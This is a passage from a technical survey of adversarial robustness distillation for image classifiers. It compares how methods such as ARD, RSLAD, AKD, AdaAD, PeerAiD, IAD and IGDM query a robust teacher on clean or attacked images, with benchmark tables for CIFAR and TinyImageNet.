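The method is also less sensitive to its settings than its clean-only predecessor. With the TRADES WideResNet as teacher, changing the temperature from 1 to 50 moved the student's robust accuracy by less than 2 points. Putting 5% weight on clean labels lowered robust accuracy from 50.42% to 46.28%, a much smaller drop than the collapse described above, and raised clean accuracy from 82.63% to 84.70%. Using 4 attack steps instead of 10 had a similar effect, giving the student 84.28% clean and 46.49% robust accuracy.

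### RSLAD: the teacher's clean output everywhere

Two years later, Zi and colleagues noticed that plain labels still appeared in ARD, both in the attack and in the optional clean term. Their method, Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), replaces them with T(x) throughout:

- the training loss is (1 − α) KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) + α KL(T(x) ‖ S(x'));
- the attack looks for the x' that maximises KL(T(x) ‖ S(x')).

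ARD's attack lowers the student's probability for the correct class, while RSLAD's searches for the point in the box where the student's whole output is furthest from the teacher's clean output. If the teacher misclassifies x, RSLAD's training doesn't correct the student, because none of its loss terms contains the true label.

In the main comparison the CIFAR-10 teacher was a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, with 53.08% AutoAttack accuracy. For CIFAR-100 Zi and colleagues used a much larger WideResNet-70-16 with 30.03%. They took each student at its most robust point in training:

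| Student and dataset | Adversarial training | TRADES | ARD | RSLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 45.83% | 49.23% | 49.19% | 51.49% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 46.32% | 47.17% | 48.34% | 50.17% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 21.79% | 23.94% | 25.65% | 26.70% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 24.71% | 24.16% | 25.53% | 26.12% |

*AutoAttack accuracy of the student.*

These figures are slightly unfair to ARD because AutoAttack did not exist when Goldblum and colleagues published. Under AutoAttack, ARD's lead over TRADES disappears for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. RSLAD still leads in every row, but its clean accuracy is lower on CIFAR-100, where its ResNet-18 student reaches 57.74% compared with 60.64% for ARD's.

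RSLAD also trained for 300 epochs and ARD for 200. Zi and colleagues reran ARD for 300 epochs and then exchanged its parts one at a time, using the ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10:

| Training loss | Attack | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | ARD | 84.40% | 49.70% |
| RSLAD | ARD | 84.44% | 49.94% |
| ARD | RSLAD | 84.70% | 50.35% |
| RSLAD | RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.49% |

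Longer training accounts for about half a point of the original 2.3-point lead. The new training loss alone adds almost nothing to that, the new attack alone adds 0.65 points, and the two together add 1.79. The soft labels seem to help most when the attack and the loss use the same definition of error.

Robust soft labels also reduced the loss of robustness late in training. Zi and colleagues' student with smoothed correct labels lost 4 points of AutoAttack accuracy from its best checkpoint to the end of training, while the student with the robust teacher's labels lost only 0.2. This would matter more than a point of peak accuracy to a designer who can't monitor robustness during training or doesn't want to spend compute on it.

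RSLAD's loss includes a clean-input term, KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)), that Goldblum and colleagues had already tried adding to ARD. They reported slightly higher clean accuracy but sharply lower robustness. Zi and colleagues found no such drop in robustness as long as the adversarial term had at least as much weight as the clean term. Robustness levelled off beyond equal weighting and was highest when the adversarial term had five times the weight. The two teams used different temperatures and attacks, and neither isolated the reason their results differed.

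### More robust teachers, similar students

Attacking the student does not make every robust teacher a good one. Zi and colleagues ran RSLAD with six teachers and the same ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10:

| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.23% | 50.75% |
| ResNet-34 | 50.46% | 50.64% |
| ResNet-50 | 50.47% | 50.80% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% | 51.49% |
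| WideResNet-34-20 | 56.86% | 50.49% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.20% | 50.27% |

The teachers' scores span 8 points, while the students' span little more than 1. Zi and colleagues call this robust saturation and suggest that the largest teachers are too complex for a small student to learn from.

Lee and Chung (2025) dispute that explanation. Across a more varied set of teachers, they found no consistent trend in the students' results by teacher architecture. They point instead to how well attacks on the student transfer to the teacher. Lee and Chung (2026) later measured the entropy of the teacher's outputs, or how widely the teacher spreads its probability across classes, on the images the student can't learn robustly. They found that this entropy strongly indicates how robust the student will be.

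Both accounts resemble Seguin and colleagues' explanation for clean-only distillation, in that an overconfident T(x) is a poor target. The consequences are milder when the student trains on adversarial inputs. Lee and Chung's most robust teacher produced a poor student that still had some robustness.

### The comparison in 2026

The results above come from different teachers, attacks and training schedules. Melis and colleagues avoid most of these differences in their June 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10, which uses a seven-layer network as both teacher and student. Besides the two student inputs, the comparison includes RSLAD and a feature-matching loss, which adds the squared distance ‖h_S(x') − h_T(x)‖², scaled by the number of features, to the cross-entropy on the attacked image.

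| Loss | Student trains on | Clean / AutoAttack at 2/255 | Clean / AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the teacher itself) | – | 88.67% / 72.41% | 78.95% / 42.48% |
| KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) | x | 89.89% / 30.72% | 81.32% / 0.52% |
| KL(T(x) ‖ S(x')) | x' | 88.64% / 73.62% | 77.08% / 41.64% |
| RSLAD | x and x' | 87.88% / 73.32% | 76.47% / 42.38% |
| Feature matching | x' | 89.52% / 73.55% | 78.95% / 37.49% |

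Training the student on x' instead of x lowers clean accuracy by 4.24 points at 8/255 and 1.25 points at 2/255, which is small compared with the gain in robustness. RSLAD's refinements raise or lower AutoAttack accuracy by less than a point. Feature matching does as well as the other methods at 2/255 but scores about 5 points below the teacher at 8/255, though its student keeps all of the teacher's clean accuracy.

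The 0.52% is probably near the worst that clean-only distillation can do. The teacher at 8/255 appears to be one that Melis and colleagues trained for 240 epochs, and they left the temperature at 1. Seguin and colleagues found evidence that long teacher training and a KL loss on unsoftened probabilities both hurt transfer on clean images. Stopping the teacher's training early and using an L1 loss on its logits might well have transferred much more robustness.

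But the same teacher, at the same temperature, passed on nearly all its robustness once the student trained on attacked images. Distillation on clean images alone needs either a teacher that has not overfitted or both a large student and access to the teacher's internal activations. Querying the teacher on clean images works reliably only when the student trains on attacked ones, and the successes of 2019 and 2021, which trained the student only on clean images, now look like special cases.

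### Clean queries in certified training

Melis and colleagues ran this comparison to choose a component for AD-CERT, a method for training networks whose robustness a verifier can prove. Its loss is

(1 − α) KL(T(x) ‖ S(x')) + α L_IBP

The first term is the same as in ARD. The second uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes the whole box of allowed inputs through the network. At each layer, IBP computes ranges guaranteed to contain every value the layer can output for those inputs, and the final ranges give a worst case for every logit. L_IBP is the cross-entropy in that worst case, so it is never smaller than the loss under the strongest possible attack.

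The teachers' certified accuracy is practically zero. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images for any teacher within 1,000 seconds per image. The teacher therefore contributes accuracy and resistance to actual attacks, while the IBP term makes the student's robustness provable. On CIFAR-10, the students reached 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. The best earlier results for standard networks of this kind were 64.60% and 35.52%, although a specialised architecture, SortNet, reaches 40.39% at 8/255.

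Melis and colleagues also replaced ARD's loss with RSLAD's. Certified accuracy fell by 0.41 to 0.84 points in all three settings they tried, and clean accuracy rose by at most 0.66 points.

The earlier figures of 64.60% and 35.52% are for CC-Dist, the method from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, which trains the student to match the teacher's features on clean inputs instead of its outputs. When Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist with the same teacher and training library as AD-CERT, it had higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT but lower certified accuracy at 2/255 (59.80% against 65.20%). They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap, and this seems likely because CC-Dist's published result was 64.60%.

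## Methods that query the teacher on adversarial inputs

These methods run the teacher on the same adversarial input x' as the student, so the target changes with the attack. One argument for this is that the student should match the teacher on its training inputs. Another is that the appropriate label for a perturbed image may differ from the original image's label.

### Matching the teacher where the student trains

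A network's robustness depends on its outputs inside the boxes around images, so a student meant to inherit that robustness should agree with its teacher there. Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, write this goal as

∫∫ D(S(x + δ), T(x + δ)) dδ dx

where D is a distance between two outputs and the integrals run over all images and all allowed changes. Clean-only distillation covers just the points where δ is zero. ARD trains the student on perturbed images, but it compares the student's output there with the teacher's output at x. Only an adversarial query compares the two networks on the same perturbed image.

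This is a good argument about how to copy a teacher, but it doesn't show that an exact copy is the right goal. ARD's students were sometimes more robust than their teachers, whereas an exact copy would be only as robust as its teacher.

### Labels for perturbed images

Adversarial training gives the adversarial input x' the label of the clean input x. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that this makes some labels wrong. Suppose an attack changes a cat photograph so that its true class probabilities become 90% cat and 10% other animals. If all such images keep the label "cat", about a tenth of those labels are wrong, meaning that they differ from a class drawn from the true probabilities. Each change is slight, but adversarial training changes every image in the training set.

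To show that such a mismatch must arise, Dong and colleagues consider an ideal classifier f that outputs the true probabilities, and an attack that takes one gradient step of length ε against it. Under some assumptions about how smooth and how curved f is, the distance between the true probabilities at x and at x' is at least

(ε/2) · (1 − f(x)_y) · σ_m/L − (ε²/4) · σ_M

Here f(x)_y is the true probability of the labelled class, L limits how fast that probability can change, and σ_m and σ_M are that probability's smallest and largest curvature in the box. For small perturbations, the guaranteed mismatch grows with ε and is larger for images that were ambiguous before perturbation. If an image certainly belongs to the labelled class, f(x)_y is 1 and the bound does not guarantee any mismatch.

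Real attacks target a trained network rather than the ideal one. Dong and colleagues prove that an adversarially trained network approximates the true probabilities, with an error that depends on the number of small regions needed to cover the training images. Few CIFAR-10 images lie within 8/255 of one another, so this guarantee is probably too loose to be of much use in practice.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They used an adversarially trained network to attack 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a new network on the fixed results in the ordinary way. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted. It did not overfit when trained on the original images, or on images with enough random noise to produce a similar test error. Something specific to adversarial changes therefore makes the copied labels harder to learn from, but it isn't necessarily a change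 in what the image shows.

As a remedy, Dong and colleagues propose querying the teacher on the adversarial input x'. They adversarially train one network, then use it to teach a second network of the same architecture. The second network's training target is λT(x') + (1 − λ)y, which mixes the teacher's prediction on x' with the label y. They prove that a suitable temperature brings T(x') closer to the true class probabilities where the teacher classifies x' correctly. Where the teacher misclassifies x', mixing in the label helps, provided one class has a true probability of at least one half. They choose the temperature and λ by minimising the cross-entropy on attacked validation images.

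| Target for x' | CIFAR-10, best / last epoch | CIFAR-100, best / last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 47.35% / 41.42% | 24.79% / 19.75% |
| Teacher at temperature 2, λ = 0.5 | 48.76% / 46.33% | 25.77% / 23.58% |
| Teacher with automatic settings | 49.05% / 48.80% | 26.36% / 26.24% |

*AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18.*

The automatic settings almost eliminate robust overfitting. However, Dong and colleagues did not try T(x) as the target, and clean queries can have the same effect. Zi and colleagues' clean-query student lost only 0.2 points between its best and last epochs, compared with 0.25 points for the automatic settings. The label-noise argument is strong against plain labels but weaker against T(x), which already gives some probability to the other classes.

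### AKD: mixing the teacher's output with the label

Maroto and colleagues arrived at nearly the same target in Adversarial Knowledge Distillation (AKD). Its loss is

CE(S(x'), αT(x') + (1 − α)y)

The cross-entropy with a soft target differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, so it has the same gradient. In each training step, AKD attacks the student with 7 rounds of PGD on the correct label, runs the teacher once on the resulting adversarial input, and updates the student using a mix of the teacher's output and the label as the target.

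Maroto and colleagues run the teacher on x' so that the student learns to match the teacher's function in the region where attacks operate. They add the label to compensate for the uneven quality of the teacher's outputs, since even a robust teacher fails to learn some training images properly. They also expect the soft part of the target to discourage overconfidence, which may make the student's output change more slowly around each image.

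Their strongest results come from distilling one WideResNet-28 into another. They trained both networks with additional generated images and weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with an average of the weights from throughout training.

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean / AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 87.78% / 58.18% | 61.98% / 29.58% |
| AKD student, no label (α = 1) | 88.09% / 60.55% | 61.86% / 30.58% |
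| AKD student, 20% label (α = 0.8) | 88.40% / 61.23% | 62.18% / 30.67% |

On CIFAR-10, T(x') alone accounts for 2.37 points of the 3.05-point gain in AutoAttack accuracy, and label mixing adds the other 0.68. On CIFAR-100, mixing adds only 0.09 points. The automatic method of Dong and colleagues also gave the label a share of 15% to 20% on each of its three datasets, so the small share does not seem to be specific to one training setup. But the table includes no student trained on T(x), so it doesn't show whether T(x) would have worked as well as T(x').

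The gains varied more between datasets with smaller networks. A ResNet-18 distilled from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 47.66% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.99% without a teacher. On CIFAR-100 the improvement was much larger, from 19.67% to 24.61%. Maroto and colleagues attribute this to the many similar classes in CIFAR-100, which make soft labels more informative.

Averaging the outputs of four such teachers raised the two students' accuracy further, to 47.96% and 24.93%. On CIFAR-10, the four teachers combined were slightly less robust under PGD than one, so the student probably benefited from better soft labels rather than from a more robust teacher.

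### Comparing AKD with RSLAD

Maroto and colleagues also compared AKD with RSLAD, which uses T(x) as its target, using ResNet-18 teachers and students on CIFAR-10. They added label mixing to RSLAD and stopped the teachers' training early for both methods. With an adversarially trained teacher, AKD had 82.70% standard accuracy and 47.66% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 82.60% and 47.31% for RSLAD.

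The difference of 0.35 points is about twice the standard deviation of AKD's result over four runs, which was 0.17. Even if the difference is real, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's input. RSLAD's loss has a second term, absent from AKD's, that trains the student on original images. Maroto and colleagues also studied label mixing separately for each method and found RSLAD's best trade-off between accuracy and robustness near α = 0.5, whereas this AKD student used α = 0.75. RSLAD as originally published also uses its own attack.

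Their results with less robust teachers are more informative, because the difference between the methods changes in a regular way:

| Perturbation limit in the teacher's training | RSLAD, clean / AutoAttack | AKD, clean / AutoAttack | AKD's difference in AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 85.47% / 46.39% | 86.28% / 44.63% | −1.76 |
| 2/255 | 85.40% / 46.51% | 86.25% / 46.13% | −0.38 |
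| 8/255 | 82.60% / 47.31% | 82.70% / 47.66% | +0.35 |

One would expect this from the gradients. The two queries differ only by T(x') − T(x), which is mostly error when the teacher is fragile. As the teacher becomes more robust, receiving T(x') harms the student less.

Later studies by Huang and colleagues and by Lee and Chung compared RSLAD with AKD using larger teachers. Their main experiments covered a total of 13 combinations of teacher, student and dataset, and RSLAD had the higher AutoAttack accuracy in 9. Its largest lead was on TinyImageNet, where it reached 21.42% against AKD's 17.73%.

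The adversarial query may not be the cause of this. AKD also includes true labels in the target, and Lee and Chung found that adding true labels to a teacher's outputs made students depend more on their particular training data. AdaAD, which uses an adversarial query but no labels in the target, beat RSLAD in all seven of Lee and Chung's combinations.

### AdaAD: attacking the disagreement

In AKD the teacher has no influence on the attack, which looks for a point where the student misclassifies the image. The teacher then supplies a target for that point. Huang and colleagues wanted to minimise the disagreement between the networks over the whole box, as in the integral above, but evaluating every point is impossible. Their method, Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (AdaAD, 2023), searches for the point of greatest disagreement and trains the student there. If the search succeeds, the loss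 at that point is an upper bound on the loss elsewhere in the box.

One training step goes as follows:

1. Start a PGD search in the box around x.
2. Run both networks on the current image x + δ and compute KL(T(x + δ) ‖ S(x + δ)).
3. Compute the gradient of this divergence with respect to the pixels, which requires going backwards through the teacher as well as the student.
4. Move the image by 2/255 in the direction that increases the divergence, clip it to the box, and return to step 2 until the search has taken 10 steps.
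5. Run both networks on the final image x* and update only the student's weights.

With the target written first, the training loss is

(1 − α) KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) + α KL(T(x*) ‖ S(x*))

Huang and colleagues set α to 1 in their experiments, which removes the clean term. RSLAD's attack also increases a divergence between teacher and student, but it uses the teacher's fixed output T(x), so it does not require gradients through the teacher.

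The point x* need not be adversarial in the usual sense. In the earlier example with three classes, the student misclassifies x', but its output diverges from T(x') by only 0.006. AdaAD would instead search for an image where the two outputs differ more. The search can also end at an image that the student classifies correctly and the teacher misclassifies, and the loss then pulls the student towards the teacher's mistake.

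AdaAD requires considerably more computation per step than AKD, which needs just one forward pass through the teacher. Jung, Jang and colleagues (2024) measured training times on one GPU, with a WideResNet-34-10 as both teacher and student, for the supplement to *PeerAiD*, a paper about a later method. Distillation took 28.89 hours with AdaAD and 26.21 with RSLAD, and training the teacher took another 11.64 hours in both cases.

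The difference per epoch is probably larger than these totals suggest, because Jung and colleagues used each method's original settings. If they trained AdaAD for 200 epochs and RSLAD for 300, as in the original papers, AdaAD took about 65% longer per epoch. The gap should also grow when the teacher is much larger than the student. With Goldblum and colleagues' WideResNet teacher and MobileNetV2 student, running the teacher would account for nearly all the arithmetic in AdaAD's attack.

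### What AdaAD achieved

Huang and colleagues' best result is a ResNet-18 with 54.23% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, distilled from a WideResNet-34-20 teacher with 57.71%. The previous best ResNet-18 on RobustBench trained without additional data had 52.48%.

Much of this result depends on a larger search box during training. With the usual limit of 8/255, the same student reached 51.37%. Raising the training limit to 32/255 while still testing at 8/255 added nearly 3 points and hardly changed clean accuracy. With a less robust teacher, the larger box raised AutoAttack accuracy from 50.06% to 52.86%, above the teacher's own 51.79%.

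At 32/255, all the other methods Huang and colleagues tested, including AKD, fell below 60% clean accuracy and 40% AutoAttack accuracy. They explain that a fixed target becomes harder to fit as the perturbation limit grows, while AdaAD's target changes with the image. This can't be the full explanation, because AKD also runs its teacher on the perturbed image. But AKD attacks the correct label, so a larger limit gives it much harsher images, while AdaAD only searches for points where the student and teacher disagree.

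A second variant, AdaIAD, combines AdaAD with introspective distillation, in which the student relies less on the teacher where the teacher is unreliable. With the more robust teacher and the usual box, it raised the ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy from 51.37% to 52.96%. But it lowered a MobileNetV2's accuracy from 47.97% to 46.03% with the less robust teacher.

None of these ablations separates the effect of AdaAD's attack from that of its target. AdaAD differs from RSLAD in both. Like AKD, it queries the teacher on adversarial inputs, but it uses a different attack and removes the label. The following results are all for ResNet-18 students trained with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The 2023 results are from Huang and colleagues, and the 2025 results are from Lee and Chung.

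| Year | Dataset | Teacher | TRADES, no teacher | RSLAD | AKD | AdaAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CIFAR-10 | 51.79% | 49.21% | 48.45% | 48.37% | 50.06% |
| 2023 | CIFAR-10 | 57.71% | 49.21% | 48.66% | 49.26% | 51.37% |
| 2025 | CIFAR-10 | 57.71% | 46.46% | 50.58% | 49.03% | 52.43% |
| 2025 | CIFAR-10 | 63.38% | 46.46% | 40.57% | 40.95% | 43.27% |
| 2025 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 46.46% | 44.42% | 41.79% | 44.55% |
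| 2023 | CIFAR-100 | 30.57% | 25.02% | 27.77% | 26.06% | 26.74% |
| 2025 | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 22.32% | 22.66% | 20.61% | 23.15% |

*AutoAttack accuracy of each teacher and student.*

RSLAD's result differs by 1.92 points between the second and third rows, even though both use the same teacher. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between methods within a row, so small differences in any one paper are weak evidence. AdaAD's lead over AKD is more convincing because it appears in every row. Both methods query the teacher on perturbed images, so something else must explain the lead.

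With the two most robust CIFAR-10 teachers, which hardly react to the student's attacks, all three distillation methods did worse than TRADES.

### Can the teacher handle the student's attacks?

The main objection to adversarial queries is that a robust teacher has trained on attacks against itself, while distillation uses attacks against the student. Zhu and colleagues observed that the teacher's accuracy on attacks against the student falls as distillation proceeds. Jung and colleagues found the same on both CIFAR datasets, and the accuracy dropped further when they lowered the learning rate. They propose training the teacher on attacks against the student instead.

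Their method, PeerAiD, has no robust teacher in the usual sense. It starts from two untrained networks, the student and a "peer", and trains them together:

1. Attack the student by looking for the x' that maximises KL(P(x) ‖ S(x')), where P is the peer's output.
2. Train the peer to classify x' correctly, with a second term that keeps its output close to the student's.
3. Train the student on x' with three terms: the correct label, the peer's output P(x'), and the student's own output on the original image.

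The attack therefore uses a clean query, and the training target uses an adversarial one. Nothing attacks the peer, so it learns to resist only the student's attacks. Jung and colleagues compared three possible teachers on CIFAR-100, all of them ResNet-18s:

| Network | Clean images | Attacks on itself | Attacks on its student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher | 57.30% | 24.15% | 39.46% |
| Teacher with ordinary training | 75.48% | 0.00% | 43.05% |
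| Peer | 75.63% | 0.00% | 69.19% |

*Accuracy on test images.*

The robust teacher mislabels about 43% of the clean images and about 61% of the student's adversarial images, so the attack adds about 18 points of error. Most of the teacher's unreliability has nothing to do with the attack and would affect a clean query too. The 61% error rate therefore supports the objection less than it seems to. The teacher with ordinary training did slightly better on its own student's attacks than the robust teacher did on its student's, although the ordinary teacher's student was less robust and the attacks were different.

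The peer is far more accurate on the student's attacks, even though it has no resistance to attacks on itself. Evidently, a teacher queried on adversarial inputs doesn't need to be robust in general, as long as it gives good outputs on the images the student produces.

PeerAiD's students also did well:

| Dataset | RSLAD, clean / AutoAttack | AdaAD, clean / AutoAttack | PeerAiD, clean / AutoAttack |
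|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.00% / 51.03% | 81.41% / 50.08% | 85.01% / 52.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.45% / 25.96% | 56.08% / 25.03% | 59.35% / 27.33% |
| TinyImageNet | 43.19% / 17.17% | 49.97% / 18.16% | 55.19% / 21.67% |

*ResNet-18 students, with a ResNet-18 as teacher or peer.*

Part of the lead comes from weight averaging, which Jung and colleagues used for PeerAiD but not for RSLAD or AdaAD in this comparison. On TinyImageNet, PeerAiD without averaging reached 20.00%, still above the 18.43% that AdaAD reached with averaging. With a MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-10, PeerAiD barely beat RSLAD, at 50.02% against 49.85%. PeerAiD took 30.50 hours, less than AdaAD's total of 40.53, because it needs no separately trained teacher.

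It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from P(x'), because the student's loss also includes a term that keeps its outputs on x and x' close together, which neither RSLAD nor AdaAD has. The supplement to *PeerAiD* also lists a weight of 0 for the peer's term and 1 for the correct label's on CIFAR-10, which would mean that the student never trains on P(x'). The two weights are probably swapped, since Jung and colleagues list the same weights for CIFAR-100 but describe varying the temperature of the peer's term there, which would have no effect if its weight were 0.

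In CARD, Li and colleagues adapt the teacher after a round of distillation. They freeze the student, use its feedback to refine the teacher, and then use the refined teacher to improve the student further. Freezing the student keeps the feedback stable, whereas PeerAiD's peer has to adapt to a student that changes at every step.

PeerAiD's success is hard to reconcile with Lee and Chung's view that students do badly when few of their attacks transfer to the teacher. They count an attack as transferring if it moves the teacher's output closer to its output under a direct attack than to its clean output. PeerAiD's teacher, the peer, keeps its features for x' close to those for x and far from those under attacks on itself, so few of the student's attacks should count as transferable. Yet PeerAiD's CIFAR-100 student showed almost no robust overfitting, with robust accuracy of 27.33% at its best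 epoch and 27.28% at the end of training.

Confidence may explain this better than transferability. Lee and Chung later traced overfitting to confident targets on images that the student can't learn robustly. They counted 8,979 such images for a MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for a WideResNet-34-10, so a large teacher can be confident on thousands of images that a small student can't learn robustly. A peer trained from scratch with the student's architecture may be less confident on those images, at least early in training. Jung and colleagues did not measure the peer's confidence, and Lee and Chung did not include PeerAiD in their comparisons.

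## Methods that use both inputs or choose for each image

A designer can also run the teacher on both x and x'. The second output can serve as another target for the student, but several methods instead use it to decide how much weight to give each image, or to show the student how the teacher's output changes between the two inputs.

### Checking the teacher on the attacked image

Zhu and colleagues built introspective adversarial distillation (IAD) around their observation that the teacher's accuracy on the student's attacks falls during training. Where the teacher has become unreliable, the student learns partly from its own output on the original image. They distinguish three cases:

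| Teacher on x | Teacher on x' | What the student should match on x' |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | The teacher's output |
| Correct | Wrong | The teacher's output and its own output on x |
| Wrong | Wrong | Its own output on x |

Matching S(x') to S(x) can't correct a wrong prediction, but it makes the student's output more stable, as in TRADES. Zhu and colleagues rule out a fourth case, in which the teacher is wrong on x but correct on x', reasoning that an attack only makes a wrong prediction worse. That would be true of an attack on the teacher, but here the attack targets the student, so it could occasionally change the teacher's prediction from wrong to right.

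In Zhu and colleagues' plot for CIFAR-10, the first group shrinks but stays between roughly 38,000 and 46,000 of the 50,000 training images, so the teacher remains correct on most of them.

The method itself doesn't sort images. It computes a trust weight from the adversarial query,

α = T(x')_y^β

where T(x')_y is the probability the teacher gives the correct class on the attacked image, and β is 0.1 in the main experiments. Such a small exponent makes the weight very forgiving. A teacher that gives the correct class 45% gets a weight of 0.92, and one that gives it 1% still gets 0.63. The weight also ignores the teacher's prediction on x, so it can't tell the second case from the third.

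There are two versions of the loss. IAD-I extends ARD, which uses a clean query:

KL(T(x) ‖ S(x')) + (1 − α) KL(S(x) ‖ S(x'))

IAD-I uses the teacher's clean output as the target for every image, including those the teacher misclassifies, and uses the adversarial query only to set the weight of the second loss term. IAD-II instead takes its target from T(x') and multiplies the term containing that target by α. It also adds the correct label and a second teacher with ordinary training, which also runs on x'. So only IAD-I uses both clean and adversarial queries. Both versions keep α at 1 early in training, when the student's own outputs are still poor.

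IAD-I and IAD-II produced small gains in AutoAttack accuracy with ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. IAD-I scored 0.25 to 0.61 points higher than ARD, and IAD-II scored 0.09 to 0.59 points higher than its own base method.

Zhu and colleagues' ablations suggest that the adversarial query contributes little to this. When they replaced 1 − α with a constant 0.5, which requires no adversarial query, the IAD-I student's accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 52.14% to 52.77%, while its clean accuracy fell from 82.09% to 81.46%. Multiplying the teacher's term in IAD-I by α, as the idea of partial trust suggests, lowered PGD accuracy by 0.08 to 0.72 points on all three datasets they tested. That makes sense because α measures the teacher's reliability on x', while the target comes from x.

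IAD's advantage over ARD also disappeared with stronger teachers. Lee and Chung (2025) distilled ResNet-18 students from 15 RobustBench teachers. IAD produced the more robust student for five teachers and ARD for ten, and the difference was always less than one point. A strong teacher probably stays confident in the correct class under the student's attacks, which keeps α close to 1 and makes IAD-I nearly the same as ARD.

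### Matching how the output changes

*Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (Lee, Cho and Kim, 2023) uses additional queries to transfer the teacher's gradient with respect to the input pixels, which describes how the teacher's output responds to small changes in the image.

Their module, IGDM, avoids computing the gradient by relying on the fact that adversarially trained networks are nearly linear close to an image. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each colour value. For a small change δ,

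f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ and f(x − δ) ≈ f(x) − Jδ

Subtracting the second from the first removes f(x) and leaves 2Jδ. The IGDM loss compares this difference between the two networks:

D( S(x + δ) − S(x − δ), T(x + δ) − T(x − δ) )

where δ is the perturbation found by the attack and D is a measure of distance. Lee and colleagues used KL divergence but got nearly the same results with absolute or squared differences.

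In the earlier three-class example, the teacher's output changes from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) on x to (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) on x' = x + δ. If the teacher were exactly linear, its output on x − δ would be (0.95, 0, 0.05), and subtracting this from its output on x + δ would give (−0.50, 0.40, 0.10). This is twice T(x') − T(x), the amount by which the gradients of the clean and adversarial queries differ. IGDM therefore teaches the student the change from one target to the other instead of choosing between them.

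The approximation is limited because each step matches the gradient only in the direction of δ, while a CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values. But δ changes throughout training, and it points in the directions that matter most for attacks. Lee and colleagues tested linearity on three robust CIFAR-100 teachers by adding random noise of up to 8/255, and the nonlinear part made up only 1.2% to 1.6% of the output. Random noise is a milder test than an attack of the same size.

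The IGDM loss would be zero for a student whose outputs differed from the teacher's by the same amount on every input, so IGDM needs another distillation loss alongside it. When that loss is ARD's, the teacher runs on x, x + δ and x − δ. AdaAD already queries the teacher on x + δ, so adding IGDM requires only one more query, on x − δ.

| Base method | CIFAR-100, alone / with IGDM | CIFAR-10, alone / with IGDM |
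|---|---|---|
| ARD | 24.77% / 28.79% | 49.49% / 50.20% |
| IAD | 25.15% / 27.76% | 50.09% / 51.09% |
| AKD | 25.09% / 28.86% | 48.04% / 50.87% |
| RSLAD | 26.76% / 29.78% | 52.13% / 53.10% |
| AdaAD | 28.06% / 30.32% | 52.79% / 54.02% |

*AutoAttack accuracy of ResNet-18 students. The teachers have 38.83% on CIFAR-100 and 56.94% on CIFAR-10.*

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points in these ten comparisons. Lee and colleagues tuned IGDM's weight for each case but kept the baselines' original settings, which favours IGDM somewhat. But the tuning doesn't explain much of the CIFAR-100 result, since every weight between 20 and 300 that they tried with ARD gave at least 27.85%.

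IGDM has the best evidence of any method here that the extra teacher queries help. Lee and colleagues replaced the difference between the teacher's outputs on x + δ and x − δ with zero, so the student had to give the same output on both. This kept the student's extra inputs but removed the teacher's responses to them. With ARD on CIFAR-100, the best student trained this way reached 25.98% robust accuracy, compared with 24.77% for plain ARD and 28.79% for full IGDM. About 70% of IGDM's gain over ARD therefore depended on the teacher's outputs. The zero target also reduced clean accuracy to 52.21%, while IGDM kept it at 61.62%. The experiment removes both perturbed queries together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

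AdaAD's full loss has separate terms for matching the student to the teacher on x and on x'. Lee and colleagues tried several weights for the two terms. AutoAttack accuracy was 27.82% with the adversarial term alone and lower with every mixture, down to 25.51% when the clean term had three quarters of the weight.

Separate targets penalise the student's error at each point, even if the error is the same at both, whereas IGDM penalises only the change in the error. IGDM can therefore put the student's limited capacity into responding correctly to the perturbation. This matters because a small student never matches the teacher exactly; one that did so at both points would already match the difference between them.

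Matching the gradients directly also failed. The best student across 13 loss weights reached 25.33%, and large weights badly damaged clean accuracy. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the loss being hard to optimise, since input gradients are about as detailed and noisy as the pixels.

The extra forward passes take little time compared with AdaAD's attack. When Lee and colleagues combined AdaAD's training loss and IGDM with an ordinary attack on the student alone, the student reached 29.34% at 3.36 minutes per epoch. AdaAD reached 28.06% at 10.62 minutes per epoch.

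Lee and Chung later found smaller gains from adding IGDM to AdaAD, with AutoAttack accuracy rising by 0 to 1.25 points across their 15 CIFAR-10 teachers. The gains may be smaller partly because Lee and Chung gave the IGDM term a weight of 1, whereas Lee and colleagues had used 5 or 10 with AdaAD on CIFAR-10.

### Points along the attack

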